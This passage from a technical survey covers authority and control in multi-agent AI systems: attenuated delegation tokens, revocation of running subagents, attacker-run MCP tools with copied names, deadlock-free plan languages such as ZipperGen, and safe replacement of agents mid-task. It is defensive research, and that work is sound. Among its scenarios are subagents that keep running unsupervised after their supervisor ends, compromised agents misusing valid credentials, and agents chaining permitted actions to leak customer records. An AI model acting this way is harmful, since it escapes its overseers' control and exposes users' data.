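3. **Verify offline.** When the Helper sends a write request with the token, the server starts from K and recomputes each signature in turn. If the last one matches, it checks the request against every restriction. It doesn't have to contact the Coder or any other service.
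4. **Expire.** A restriction such as "before 15:00" makes the token useless after that time. Tokens derived from it keep the restriction, so they cannot last longer.
5. **Revoke.** To end the token early, the server puts "branch-7" on a list of revoked identifiers. This also stops the Coder and everyone who holds a token derived from the Coder's. To stop only the login Helper, the Coder must have added a restriction with a separate serial number that the server can look up.

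A macaroon's signatures depend on the secret key K, so every service that verifies macaroons needs K and can therefore also create new ones, as the draft standard *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) points out. Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue one. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder.

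*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control the output of every model, but not the software that issues and checks credentials. Under that assumption, it asks that authority narrow at each step, that a stolen credential not work on another machine, that a compromised agent lose its authority promptly, and that every privileged action be traceable to a chain of delegation.

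### Proposals for AI agents

Most online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user with limited access. OAuth can record a chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority at each step. A program can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, but then every delegation needs a call to that server.

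Niyikiza's proposal lets an agent derive a narrower token itself. Each token lists the tools its holder may call and the allowed argument values. A child token cannot add tools, loosen the limits on arguments, last longer than its parent or exceed the maximum depth. It also contains the public key of its intended holder, who has to sign each call with the matching private key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. Limits on arguments must come from a fixed set of types, so a program can decide whether one limit is narrower than another. Macaroon restrictions, by contrast, are free-form conditions that the target service evaluates only when someone uses the token.

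Niyikiza submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and several other proposals compete or overlap with it. *Agent Delegation Chain* is meant to converge with it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable record of the chain to ordinary OAuth tokens, and *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) hides the underlying OAuth tokens from the agents.

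The checks add little delay or data. *AIP* (2026) describes a token chain for MCP and for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks. Verifying a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation added 340–380 bytes, so five levels need less than 2 kilobytes. In a real deployment, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay. In a test with six types of attack, it rejected all 600 attempts. But as Zhu and Wang note, its budget field sets a ceiling for each token separately, so two children could each hold a valid ceiling of 60 units from the same 100, for a total of 120.

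*A Formal Security Framework for Model Context Protocol-Based Tool Access* (Alam, 2026) combines narrow tokens with signed tool descriptions, cleaned-up context and authenticated messages. In simulations, the combination reduced successful attacks by 91.3% and increased the average delay by 4.7%. The attacks included prompt injection and context poisoning, which can misuse an agent's legitimate rights.

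*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that proposals agree on preserving the chain of delegation, narrowing authority at each step, tying it to a task and keeping evidence for audits, but it calls this an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The survey also describes a failure that valid credentials don't prevent. An orchestrator summarises the user's request, a subagent receives only part of it, and the final tool call carries a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the service can't tell whether the user wanted the action.

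### Revoking authority while grandchildren are running

Offline verification makes fast revocation difficult, because a server that checks a token without contacting another system cannot detect a recent revocation. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates the exposure as the agent's rate of actions times the token's lifetime. At one call per second, a compromised Helper with a one-hour token can make 3,600 calls before the token expires. The paper also reports that the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, considers revocation across offline chains "largely unsolved".

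*AGENTCAP* (2026) loses some of the independence of offline checks because its verifier checks every token in the chain for revocation each time, never relying on an earlier result. If the Orchestrator revokes the Coder's token, the tokens of all the Coder's descendants fail at their next use.

Even this does not stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose a Helper's subagent queues a job, and the service checks the subagent's token when it accepts the job. Someone then cancels the task, revokes the token and ends the subagent's process. All three steps succeed, but the job still runs an hour later. Stopping only the parent can be worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that continue unsupervised after their supervisor has been terminated.

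In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a stricter procedure. The issuer first stops granting anything new under the old authority. Every service then sets up a fence, after which it rejects any action that depends on that authority, including jobs already in its queue. Finally, a coordinator accounts for actions accepted before the fences and for messages in transit between services. If a service doesn't provide the necessary evidence, the result remains "indeterminate", no matter how much time passes.

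In tests, a late action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new grants. Runs that also used fences blocked it, even after a restart. Fencing works only for services that take part, and it doesn't undo anything they accepted before the fence.

An agent can receive the same authority from more than one parent. If the Orchestrator and the Coder have both authorised a Helper to write in the login directory, revoking the Coder's grant should leave the Orchestrator's in force, so the system should not delete everything below the Coder. *VERA* (2026) aims to revoke a single delegation while preserving any authority the agent also holds through another. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has been granted from the part it can currently use. When an agent higher in the chain is compromised, the system can immediately restrict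 the agents below it, before anyone revokes their credentials.

### Tools from the wrong provider

A tool's name is not a capability, because anyone can offer a tool with the same name. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured what happened when an agent had access to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one run by an attacker. The attacker controlled only its own tool's advertisement and code. The agent's task was to fetch and store a dataset. They tested five models on 12 versions of the attacker's tool, with 50 trials for each combination.

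The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool in four of the versions. "Compatible" means the attacker's tool accepted the same arguments as the real one.

| Model | Same name only | Same name and description, incompatible arguments | Same name and description, compatible arguments | Unrelated name, official-sounding description, compatible arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
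| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 84% | 42% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification in the other 94% of trials with the full copy. That is safer than choosing the wrong server, but the user must then work out which server is genuine. The figures in the last column also depend on the wording. When Anbiaee and colleagues tried five different unrelated names, the average rose to about 25% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.

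These figures come from one harmless task and are weak evidence of how often such attacks occur. They do show that refusing duplicate names would not be enough. They also show a gap in the containment proof, because a token that permits a tool by name alone might also permit the attacker's tool. The client has to tie each tool to the verified identity of its provider, and the token has to name that provider.

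### Harm within the granted rights

Containment limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses its authority and budget well. The Coder may write to the working branch, so it can delete a week's work there or add a subtle security hole. A Helper can use all 10 of its units on a pointless search. In these cases, every token is valid and no agent exceeds its parent's limits.

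Actions that are each harmless can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a Helper may read customer records to reproduce a bug and may also post questions on a public forum. It can then publish the records, and the subset rule allows this whenever the parent holds both rights. According to *Bounded Agents*, the missing controls are permissions that depend on what the agent has already done and limits on combinations of permitted operations. The gate could refuse to give both rights to one Helper, but one Helper could still read the records and pass them to another that posts them. Enforcing a rule such as "no public posts after reading customer records" therefore requires a record of past actions across the team and a way to block a post that would break the rule.

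## Coordination plans generated at runtime

Agents can block one another even when each stays within its rights. For example, if the Committer waits for a test result before it merges, and the TestRunner waits for the Committer to name the version to test, neither will ever send the message the other needs. This is called a *deadlock*. Many deadlocks occur only when messages arrive in an unusual order, so a team may pass every trial run and still get stuck later.

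Agents can easily deadlock when engineers write a separate program for each one, because every send in one program needs a matching receive in another. Engineers can instead write one plan for the whole team, in which each message is a single step, and have a compiler derive each agent's program from it. A proof that the compiler produces deadlock-free programs from every plan in its language also covers new plans, including those a language model writes during the run.

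### One plan, one program per agent

A plan of this kind is a *choreography*. *Dynamic Choreographies* (Dalla Preda, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2017) gives a short example in which a Buyer sends a product name to a Seller, who looks up the price and sends it back. The compiler turns this into two programs, a step called *endpoint projection*. The Buyer's program sends a name and waits for a price. The Seller's program waits for a name, looks up the price and sends it. The language has no way to write a send without its receive, so a programmer cannot forget one of them.

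In *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, Honda, Yoshida and Carbone check programs against a global plan instead of generating programs from it. The plan is a *global type*, which lists the kinds of messages and their order but not the computations in between. Projecting the global type gives each participant a local type, and a type checker checks the participant's program against that local type. If all the programs pass, every message in the session has a receiver that expects it, and the participants cannot deadlock.

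The ordinary versions of both methods fix the participants in advance. *Dynamic Multirole Session Types* (Deniélou and Yoshida, 2011) gives the example of a server that sends jobs to three clients and collects their answers. The guarantee of session types depends on all participants being present at the start, so the session cannot begin if one client is missing, and a fourth cannot join later. To add one, the programmer would have to end the session, write a new global type and start again. Choreographies have a similar limit, because the compiler produces programs only for the participants named in the plan.

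Deniélou and Yoshida replace the three named clients with a *role* that any number of participants can play. In the global type, the server sends a job to every current client x, and x sends back an answer. In each round, the server looks up the current clients and carries out the exchange with all of them in parallel. A lock makes latecomers wait until the current participants have finished, and Deniélou and Yoshida prove that latecomers can always join and make progress. In *Dynamically Updatable Multiparty Session Protocols*, Castro-Perez and Yoshida generate Go code from protocols with no limit on the number of participants. A role would suit the release team's Helpers, as long as they all follow the same pattern.

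Dalla Preda and colleagues let a programmer mark blocks of a choreography that new code may replace during the run, including code written after the run began. The programs remain free of deadlocks after any update because either all participants switch to the new code or none does.

*Step in Tine* (Samuelson, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains why starting new processes is harder for choreographies. The new process needs code that is compatible with the other processes. They must receive its name, and they must not wait for it after it has ended. The paper's language ties the lifetime of a new process to the block of the plan in which its name is valid, so the compiler can determine which code the process will need. The language accepts a function that starts a worker, gives it a task and collects the result. It rejects a function that starts the worker and returns a second function for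 giving it tasks later, because the worker may have ended by then and the caller would wait forever. The language sets no limit on the number of workers, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of deadlock freedom.

Even when a system uses roles or creates new processes, a programmer has to plan in advance what the new agents will do, whereas in a dynamic workflow a model writes that plan at runtime.

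### The ZipperGen language

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, describe ZipperGen, a system whose plans either a person or a language model can write. A plan P takes one of six forms:

- ε does nothing.
- msg A(x) → B(y): agent A sends the value x, and agent B stores it as y.
- act A : y = f(x): agent A carries out the action f on x and stores the result as y.
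- P₁; P₂: the agents carry out P₁, then P₂.
- if c@B then P₁ else P₂: agent B evaluates the condition c and chooses a branch.
- while c@B do P₁ exit P₂: the agents repeat P₁ as long as B finds that c is true, then carry out P₂.

An action can be a call to a language model, a tool call, an ordinary function or a decision by a person. The theory treats each action as a black box with typed inputs and outputs. A model may return any value of the right type, but it cannot send a message that is not in the plan.

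The notation @B makes B the *owner* of a decision. Only the owner evaluates the condition, so two agents can never reach different conclusions about which branch to take.

Messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent, and the sender does not wait for the receiver. One agent may also be working on P₂ while another is still working on P₁.

### A plan projected by hand

The following plan covers one bug fix by the release team. It leaves out the security scan to keep the example short. The value v is only a version number on the working branch, so the Committer receives no free text.

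```
act Coder : v = write_fix(bug)
msg Coder(v) → TestRunner(v)
act TestRunner : ok = run_tests(v)
if ok@TestRunner then
    msg TestRunner(v) → Committer(v)
    act Committer : done = merge(v)
else
    act Coder : note = explain_failure(v)
```

The compiler projects the plan onto one agent by keeping only the steps that agent takes part in. A message becomes a send for one agent and a receive for the other.

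The decision needs more care, because only the TestRunner knows the value of ok. The Coder has to find out whether to write an explanation, and the Committer has to find out whether a version is coming. The projection therefore adds a *control broadcast*, in which the owner sends its decision to every other agent that appears in either branch. The TestRunner's program becomes:

```
receive v from Coder
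ok = run_tests(v)
if ok then
    send (true, tag) to Coder
    send (true, tag) to Committer
    send v to Committer
else
    send (false, tag) to Coder
    send (false, tag) to Committer
```

The Committer's program begins by waiting for the decision:

```
receive (z, tag) from TestRunner
if z then
    receive v from TestRunner
    done = merge(v)
else
    do nothing
```

The Coder writes the fix, sends v to the TestRunner and waits for the decision in the same way. If z is false, it writes the explanation. The Orchestrator and the Security scanner don't appear in the plan, so their programs are empty and they receive no broadcast.

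The tag on a control message shows which decision the message belongs to. The tag has its own type, which ordinary messages cannot contain, so an agent cannot confuse the two kinds of message.

In every run of these programs, the merge comes after the TestRunner has reported a pass, whatever the models output. The report may still be false, as it can in the pi-calculus version of this rule.

If the compiler left out the broadcast, a failed test would leave the Committer waiting forever for a version number. Bollig and colleagues also describe a subtler fault. In their example, a Planner sends a plan to an Executor and, if the plan needs review, to a Reviewer as well. Both report to an Orchestrator. If the Executor finished first, an Orchestrator that took the first message to arrive would handle the result before the critique, and the run could no longer finish as planned. The broadcast signals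 that a critique is coming, so the Orchestrator waits for it before handling the result.

Other languages leave this work to the programmer. The grammar in *Choreographic Programming* (2026) has a separate instruction for sending one process's choice of branch to another. Many versions of session types require any participant that does not receive a decision to behave consistently in both branches, and projection fails otherwise. Because ZipperGen adds the broadcasts itself, every well-typed plan has a projection. This matters if a language model writes the plan, since the model might often break such a rule.

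The derived programs stay fairly small. For n agents and a plan with |P| elements, they have at most n|P| + 2(n − 1)|P| elements in total. For five agents and a plan with 20 elements, the limit is 260.

### The theorem and its scope

The main theorem is that the derived programs can carry out every run the plan describes, with control messages added, and that removing the control messages from any complete run of the programs gives a run the plan describes.

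The programs are also deadlock-free, in the sense that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The proof is by induction on the six forms. Sequences are the hard case, because some agents may have started P₂ while others are still in P₁. The *Zipper lemma* shows that the slower agents can always finish P₁ in a way that fits the work already done in P₂. Lean has checked all the definitions and proofs, which concern the formal language. The ZipperGen software is a separate Python program that closely follows that language.

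The theorem covers only runs that end. A partial run satisfies the definition if some continuation finishes, even if the models' outputs never lead to it. Suppose two models exchange opinions until they agree. The loop could end after any round, so the programs are deadlock-free, but the models might never agree. The paper's example, in which two models discuss a medical diagnosis, therefore includes a maximum number of rounds in the loop condition.

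Deadlock freedom does not imply the liveness property "every task gets an answer". A model call that never returns can still block every agent that needs its result, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The theorem also does not guarantee that the software running the agents gives each of them a turn.

### How a model adds a plan during the run

One of the actions in a ZipperGen plan can be a *planner*, which asks a language model for a new plan and runs it:

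1. ZipperGen gives the model the task, the actual input values, the names of the available workers, the rules of the plan language, and a list of permitted actions with their types.
2. The model writes a complete plan.
3. ZipperGen parses the plan and checks the types and the flow of data. The plan must end by returning a value that the named worker actually has at that point.
4. ZipperGen projects the plan, starts the workers with new channels between them, and runs their programs.
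5. The result goes back to the agent that called the planner.

By default, the new plan can contain only a straight sequence of actions from the list. The developer can also allow branches, loops or new actions that the model defines. If the list doesn't include merging, a plan written under the default settings cannot merge. The list therefore restricts a generated plan much as attenuation restricts a subagent.

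The deadlock guarantee also holds for the new plan because the theorem covers every well-typed plan, regardless of who wrote it or when. The new plan also runs in its own scope. Its workers have no channels to outside agents and cannot read their variables, so they cannot take a message meant for an outside agent or leave a stray one behind. In the surrounding plan, the whole run counts as one action with a typed result, and the theorem allows an action to be any computation that returns such a result.

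Claude Code's dynamic workflows have no such guarantee, because they are JavaScript programs. In a general-purpose language, a program can wait for a message that no other program will send, and no algorithm can detect every such case. The checks in step 3 are much simpler because the plan language excludes programs that can wait this way.

The separate scope controls only the messages and variables that ZipperGen manages, so an action can still change a file or call an outside service. Suppose one worker locks the login directory and waits for the billing directory, while another does the reverse. Both are stuck, even though their plan is well typed. The theorem doesn't rule out this deadlock because each worker is waiting inside an action rather than for a message.

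### Well-formed plans that are wrong

Bollig and colleagues tested the planner on a small arithmetic task. The model had to write a plan that divided the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents. For x = 2, the answer is −7. For x = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole expression as 0 in that case. Six models each had five runs per value of x, with up to eight attempts per run. After a rejected attempt, the model received its plan and the error message.

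| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These models date from April 2025 or earlier, so their acceptance rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The last two columns are more informative. All ten of GPT-4.1's plans passed the checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong result. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per plan and got nine right. A plan's acceptance is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, though there were too few runs to show that GPT-4.1 mini was the better planner.

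All the wrong plans replaced only the division with 0, not the whole expression, and so returned −10 for x = 3. A plan with this mistake gives the correct answer, −7, for x = 2, so one successful trial would not reveal it.

The release team could have the same problem if a plan ran the tests on one version and then merged a later one. The plan's types would be correct and it could not deadlock, but it would break the team's rule about testing. An additional check that both steps use the same variable could catch this particular mistake. Bollig and colleagues also suggest deriving monitors from the plan to check safety properties during the run. Causal Past Logic is one language for writing such properties.

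### What other systems check, and when

Three other systems from 2026 check different things about a plan. TraceFix searches a protocol for deadlocks, Lean4Agent checks that each step has what it needs, and Pact analyses whether agents have a reason to follow the plan.

| System | What it establishes | When | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipperGen | No plan in its language can deadlock | One proof for all plans, plus a quick check of each new plan | Every action returns a result |
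| TraceFix | One protocol has no deadlocks, conflicting locks or unread messages, within set limits | Before the run | The agents follow the steps in order |
| Lean4Agent | Earlier steps provide what each step of one workflow requires | Before the run, with a check of the trace afterwards | Each model call does what its step asks |
| Pact | No theorem yet; it computes what self-interested agents would choose | Before the agents commit to a protocol | Assumptions about what the agents want and believe |

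*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write each agent's sends and receives separately, so deadlocks are possible. TLC, a model checker, then searches every order of events and every choice the agents could make, with at most three messages waiting in each channel by default. If TLC finds a fault, the language model uses the sequence of events that led to it to repair the protocol. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Thirty passed at the first attempt, and the rest after one to four repairs. No final check took more than a minute.

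Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In a typical case, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent then had a tool call fail and resent its message, but no agent was left to receive it. ZipperGen's language prevents this fault because every send in a plan must have a matching receive.

The proof in TraceFix covers the protocol, but the agents receive the protocol only in their prompts. At runtime, a monitor blocks messages on channels outside the protocol but doesn't enforce the order of the steps. In a test on 15 tasks, checked protocols reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or *livelock* (endless activity without progress) from 31.1% to 14.1%. The remaining failures were possible partly because agents can depart from the order that TLC checked.

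*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the meaning of the steps as well as their order. A language model reads each step's instructions and writes what must be true before the step and what should be true after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything later ones need. In one workflow that failed, a step for verifying a bug fix relied on evidence from an earlier step, but the workflow ran each step without the preceding conversation, so the evidence was missing. For the release team, this kind of check could reject a plan that merges a version without first testing it.

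The result assumes that a model can do what a step asks if its starting conditions are met. After the run, Lean4Agent tests this assumption on the trace using Lean, ordinary programs and a language model as judge. In one run, it attributed a failure to a step in which a fix was treated as verified although tests were still failing.

Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed the check with workflows that failed it, using five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 14.80 percentage points more on average. On 100 questions about AI papers, the difference was 9.07 points. Each group contained only three workflows per benchmark, so some of the difference may come from the particular workflows selected. A manual review found errors in 36 of the 1,460 conditions that the model wrote, and correcting them didn't change any verdict.

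ZipperGen, TraceFix and Lean4Agent all assume that the agents want the plan to succeed. This is reasonable for a team with one owner, but less so for agents that negotiate on behalf of different people. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) extends a choreography with the choices each agent can make, the outcomes it values, and its beliefs about the world. The result is a game-theoretic model, and a program can compute how each agent might play the game.

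In their example, a seller knows the quality of a book and the buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality, so the seller asks a high price regardless of the book's quality. A buyer that anticipates this gives the price less weight. Gopinathan and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They have not yet formally defined the language's meaning or proved that the translation into games is correct.

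### The cost of a restricted language

Each ZipperGen plan has a fixed set of agents, and messages cannot contain channels, so the plan language has no equivalent of the rewiring in the pi-calculus. If the Coder discovers halfway through that a change also affects the billing code, it cannot start a Helper unless the plan has a planner action at that point. Even then, the Helper cannot ask the TestRunner a question, because its only connection to the outside is the value its plan returns.

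The language also fixes the order in which each agent receives its messages, so an agent cannot handle whichever arrives first. The plan must cover every kind of failure. If run_tests can return only "pass" or "fail", the plan has no suitable step for when the test server is down.

An experiment in *TraceFix* gives some idea of the possible drawbacks of rigid control. Xia and colleagues ran the 48 tasks with GPT-5 mini under four arrangements, with 432 runs of each. In the strictest arrangement, a mediator handled all locks and messages for the agents, so they could not break the coordination rules.

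| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, monitor on channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompts, no such monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but completed little more than half as many runs as the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt and left the last objectives unfinished. ZipperGen was not part of this experiment. A ZipperGen plan can include branches for failures that its author expects, but other failures would cause the same difficulty.

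Stricter control helped more with a weaker model. When Xia and colleagues switched to GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with the other two arrangements. More capable models may therefore gain less from strict control, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

An engineer can partly work around the limits by keeping each generated plan short and running the planner action in a loop, so the model writes a new plan after each result. The Coder could then return early to report what it found about the billing code, and the next plan could include a Helper for that code. But each plan must finish before the next one starts, so the team cannot change a plan while agents are carrying it out.

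## Changing a system while its tasks are in progress

Unlike ZipperGen, most agent systems change their arrangement of agents without waiting for tasks to finish. A task that starts under one structure and ends under another can go wrong even if both structures satisfy every invariant.

### A replacement while a patch is under test

Suppose the Orchestrator is about to replace the Coder with a version that runs on a newer model. The Coder prepares test data for its patches and attaches a label, such as D4, to each patch. The TestRunner can fetch the data through a channel to the Coder. Only the current Coder can match its labels to the data, and the new Coder numbers its data differently.

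| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The Orchestrator starts the login task and asks the Coder for a patch |
| 10:12 | The Coder returns the patch with the label D4 |
| 10:13 | The Orchestrator asks the TestRunner to test the patch |
| 10:15 | The Orchestrator starts a billing task, which doesn't need the Coder yet |
| 10:20 | The Orchestrator asks the gate to replace the Coder |
| 10:25 | The TestRunner asks the Coder for data set D4 |
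| 10:28 | The Coder finishes sending the data |
| 10:30 | The billing task needs the Coder for the first time |
| 10:35 | The TestRunner reports a pass |
| 10:38 | The Committer merges the patch, and the login task ends |
| 11:05 | The billing task ends |

At 10:20 the Coder is idle. If the gate replaces it at once, the TestRunner's request at 10:25 reaches the new Coder, which sends the data it calls D4. The patch may then pass its test on the wrong data, in which case the Committer merges it. Neither Coder is faulty, and a team that used either one throughout would have tested the patch properly.

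Replacing the Coder can cause other failures. If the TestRunner had sent its request just before the replacement, the message might have been lost with the old Coder's queue, leaving the TestRunner to wait forever. If the old Coder had been halfway through a patch, the working branch would contain half a change that the new Coder has no record of. An approval can also carry over to an agent nobody has reviewed. If a person reviewed the old Coder and allowed "the Coder" to edit the billing code, the new Coder would have that permission too. An approval should therefore name a version and lapse when the version changes.

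No program can decide in general whether it is safe to replace a component at a given moment, even if the component is idle and both versions work correctly on their own. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues prove this with a small example in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. One component computes g(g(2)), which should be 0, and another component provides g. The old g always returns 0. The new g returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1, and for any other input it runs a program h and then returns 0. Both versions give the right answer. But if the replacement happens between the two calls, the old g returns 0 for the input 2, and the new g then receives 0 and runs h. The replacement is correct only if h halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every h.

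Engineers therefore use conditions that are stricter than necessary but that software can check. These conditions all concern *transactions*, units of work that one component starts and that may involve requests to others. The login task is a transaction, and the TestRunner's request for data is part of it.

### Quiescence

*The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) introduced the most cautious of these conditions, quiescence. A component is *passive* if it has no unfinished transactions that it started and will not start new ones, although it still answers requests. It is *quiescent* if it is also not answering a request and no other component has an unfinished transaction that needs it or will start one.

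To make the Coder quiescent, the gate has to make passive every agent that could directly or indirectly cause a request to the Coder. This includes the Orchestrator, which must finish both of its tasks. The gate can replace the Coder at 11:05, after 45 minutes in which the team starts no new work.

If the gate forbade all new requests at 10:20, the TestRunner would never get its data, so the login task would never end and the Orchestrator would never become passive. Kramer and Magee's method avoids this by letting a passive component still start transactions that another component's unfinished transaction depends on, as Wermelinger (1997) explains in *A Hierarchic Architecture Model for Dynamic Reconfiguration*.

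With that exception, every component eventually becomes quiescent if every transaction ends in bounded time. Agents may break this assumption, because a Coder and a TestRunner that keep rejecting each other's work can occupy the Orchestrator indefinitely. A time limit on each task restores the bound if ordinary code enforces it.

### Tranquillity

Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a less disruptive condition in 2007. An idle component is *tranquil* if it has no unfinished transactions of its own and no neighbour is partway through a transaction that has already used the component and may use it again. The gate may therefore replace a component before a transaction first uses it or after the last use.

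The Coder is tranquil at 10:20 because the Orchestrator already has its patch and won't call it again for the login task, and the TestRunner and the billing task have not called it yet. There is no wait, but the TestRunner gets the wrong data.

The condition fails here because it treats the Orchestrator's requests and the TestRunner's requests separately. It relies on the TestRunner's internal work being independent of the Orchestrator's earlier interactions with the Coder, but the label D4 connects the two. *An Architectural Approach to Ensure Globally Consistent Dynamic Reconfiguration of Component-Based Systems*, by Ghafari, Jamshidi and colleagues, gives a similar case in which the old version of a component compresses a message that the new version cannot decompress. In a travel-booking application, Baresi and colleagues found a 5–10% chance of inconsistency under tranquillity, depending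 on the load.

A component may also never become tranquil. If tasks keep overlapping, one of them may always be between its first and last use of the Coder.

### Version consistency

Xiaoxing Ma and colleagues closed the gap in 2011 with *version consistency*, which requires a task and everything done on its behalf, however indirectly, to use a single version of the component. The login task may use the old Coder or the new one, but not both.

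To check this, software records two kinds of links to the Coder and labels each with the task it belongs to. A past link means an agent has used the Coder for that task, and a future link means an agent may still do so. The Coder is *free* if it is idle and no task has both kinds of link to it. Baresi and colleagues prove that replacing a free component is always version consistent.

At 10:20 the login task has a past link from the Orchestrator and a future link from the TestRunner, so the gate has to wait. At 10:28 the login task's future link disappears. The billing task has only a future link, which doesn't prevent the replacement, so the gate can replace the Coder after waiting eight minutes.

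This calculation assumes that the software can determine at 10:28 that no agent will call the Coder again for the login task. Baresi and colleagues determine this by analysing the components' code. But a language model chooses each call during the task, so the only safe estimate is that an agent may use any of its channels until its task ends. Under that estimate, the login task occupies the Coder until 10:38. Baresi and colleagues note that their method becomes similar to quiescence without information about future calls. A ZipperGen plan could supply some of this information because it lists the remaining messages.

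The gate can also influence when the Coder becomes free. It can wait. It can block each task's first request to the Coder while letting through requests from tasks that have already used it. Or it can run both versions side by side, keeping each existing task on the version it started with and sending new tasks to the new version.

| Condition | Time of the replacement | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
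| Quiescence | 11:05 | No new tasks for 45 minutes |
| Tranquillity | 10:20 | Tests on the wrong data |
| Version consistency, future calls known | 10:28 | None |
| Version consistency, future calls unknown, waiting | 11:05 or later | New tasks can prolong the wait without limit |
| Version consistency, future calls unknown, blocking | 10:38 | The billing task waits 8 minutes |
| Version consistency, future calls unknown, two versions | 10:20, with the old Coder staying until 10:38 | Two Coders for 18 minutes |

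Blocking can cause a deadlock. If the billing task has locked a file that the login task needs, and the gate is blocking the billing task's first request to the Coder, neither task can continue.

Running two versions at once is usually the best choice for the Coder, since starting a second agent takes few resources. The two Coders need separate working copies of the code, because version consistency depends on tasks not interfering with one another. This method would be wrong for the Committer, because two agents would be able to merge changes for a while.

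In *Change Is the Only Constant*, Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi (2022) simulated these choices on 106 realistic business workflows, starting a new run of each about every 66 seconds. Simply waiting for a safe moment delayed an update by 40 hours on average. Blocking reduced the delay to 6.3 minutes when tranquillity was excluded, and running two versions reduced it to half a minute. When tranquillity was combined with blocking, 47.2% of the workflow runs deadlocked.

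They also avoided many of the waits by letting a component change whenever it is idle, provided the update doesn't alter its behaviour. In a simulation where 90% of updates left behaviour unchanged, this rule reduced the interruption to workflows by 47.8% compared with version consistency. Agents would benefit much less, because a new model or a reworded instruction might change any answer.

### Moving state and undoing changes

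A replacement also needs the old component's state. Baresi and colleagues define an update as including a *state transfer function*, which turns the old version's state into a starting state for the new one. The Coder's state includes its conversation, its unspent budget, its rights, its Helpers and what its labels mean.

Ordinary code should transfer everything except the conversation. It can move the Coder's 30 units without copying them and give the Helpers a new parent in the same step. The conversation is harder to transfer because a summary by the old model may omit the reason for a decision, while the full text may mean something different to the new model. The new Coder can answer the TestRunner correctly if the state transfer includes a table of the old labels, but someone has to know in advance that the labels matter.

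Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, store each session in a log outside the agent's process, so they don't need a summary. If the process dies, a new one reads the log and continues. In each of 80 trials, they killed the process at one of four points in a tool call. All 80 sessions recovered and repeated only the calls not yet in the log.

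Even that repetition can do harm. If a process dies after making a payment but before recording it, its replacement may pay again. Jia and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to calls that are safe to repeat. The log restores what the agent has read and done, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do next, because the model may respond differently to the same history.

If the new Coder turns out to be worse, the team may want to restore the old one. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, define a calculus in which every change a component makes to its shared surroundings comes with an inverse that undoes it. The runtime keeps these inverses and applies them when it removes the component. Existing software often lacks such a mechanism. Of the 100 most-installed extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code, 87 contain executable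 code, and removing any of these requires restarting the process that runs all extensions. Shi and colleagues expect clean removal to be needed more in future agent software that rewrites its own components with little human oversight, because a faulty change could disable the process needed to repair it.

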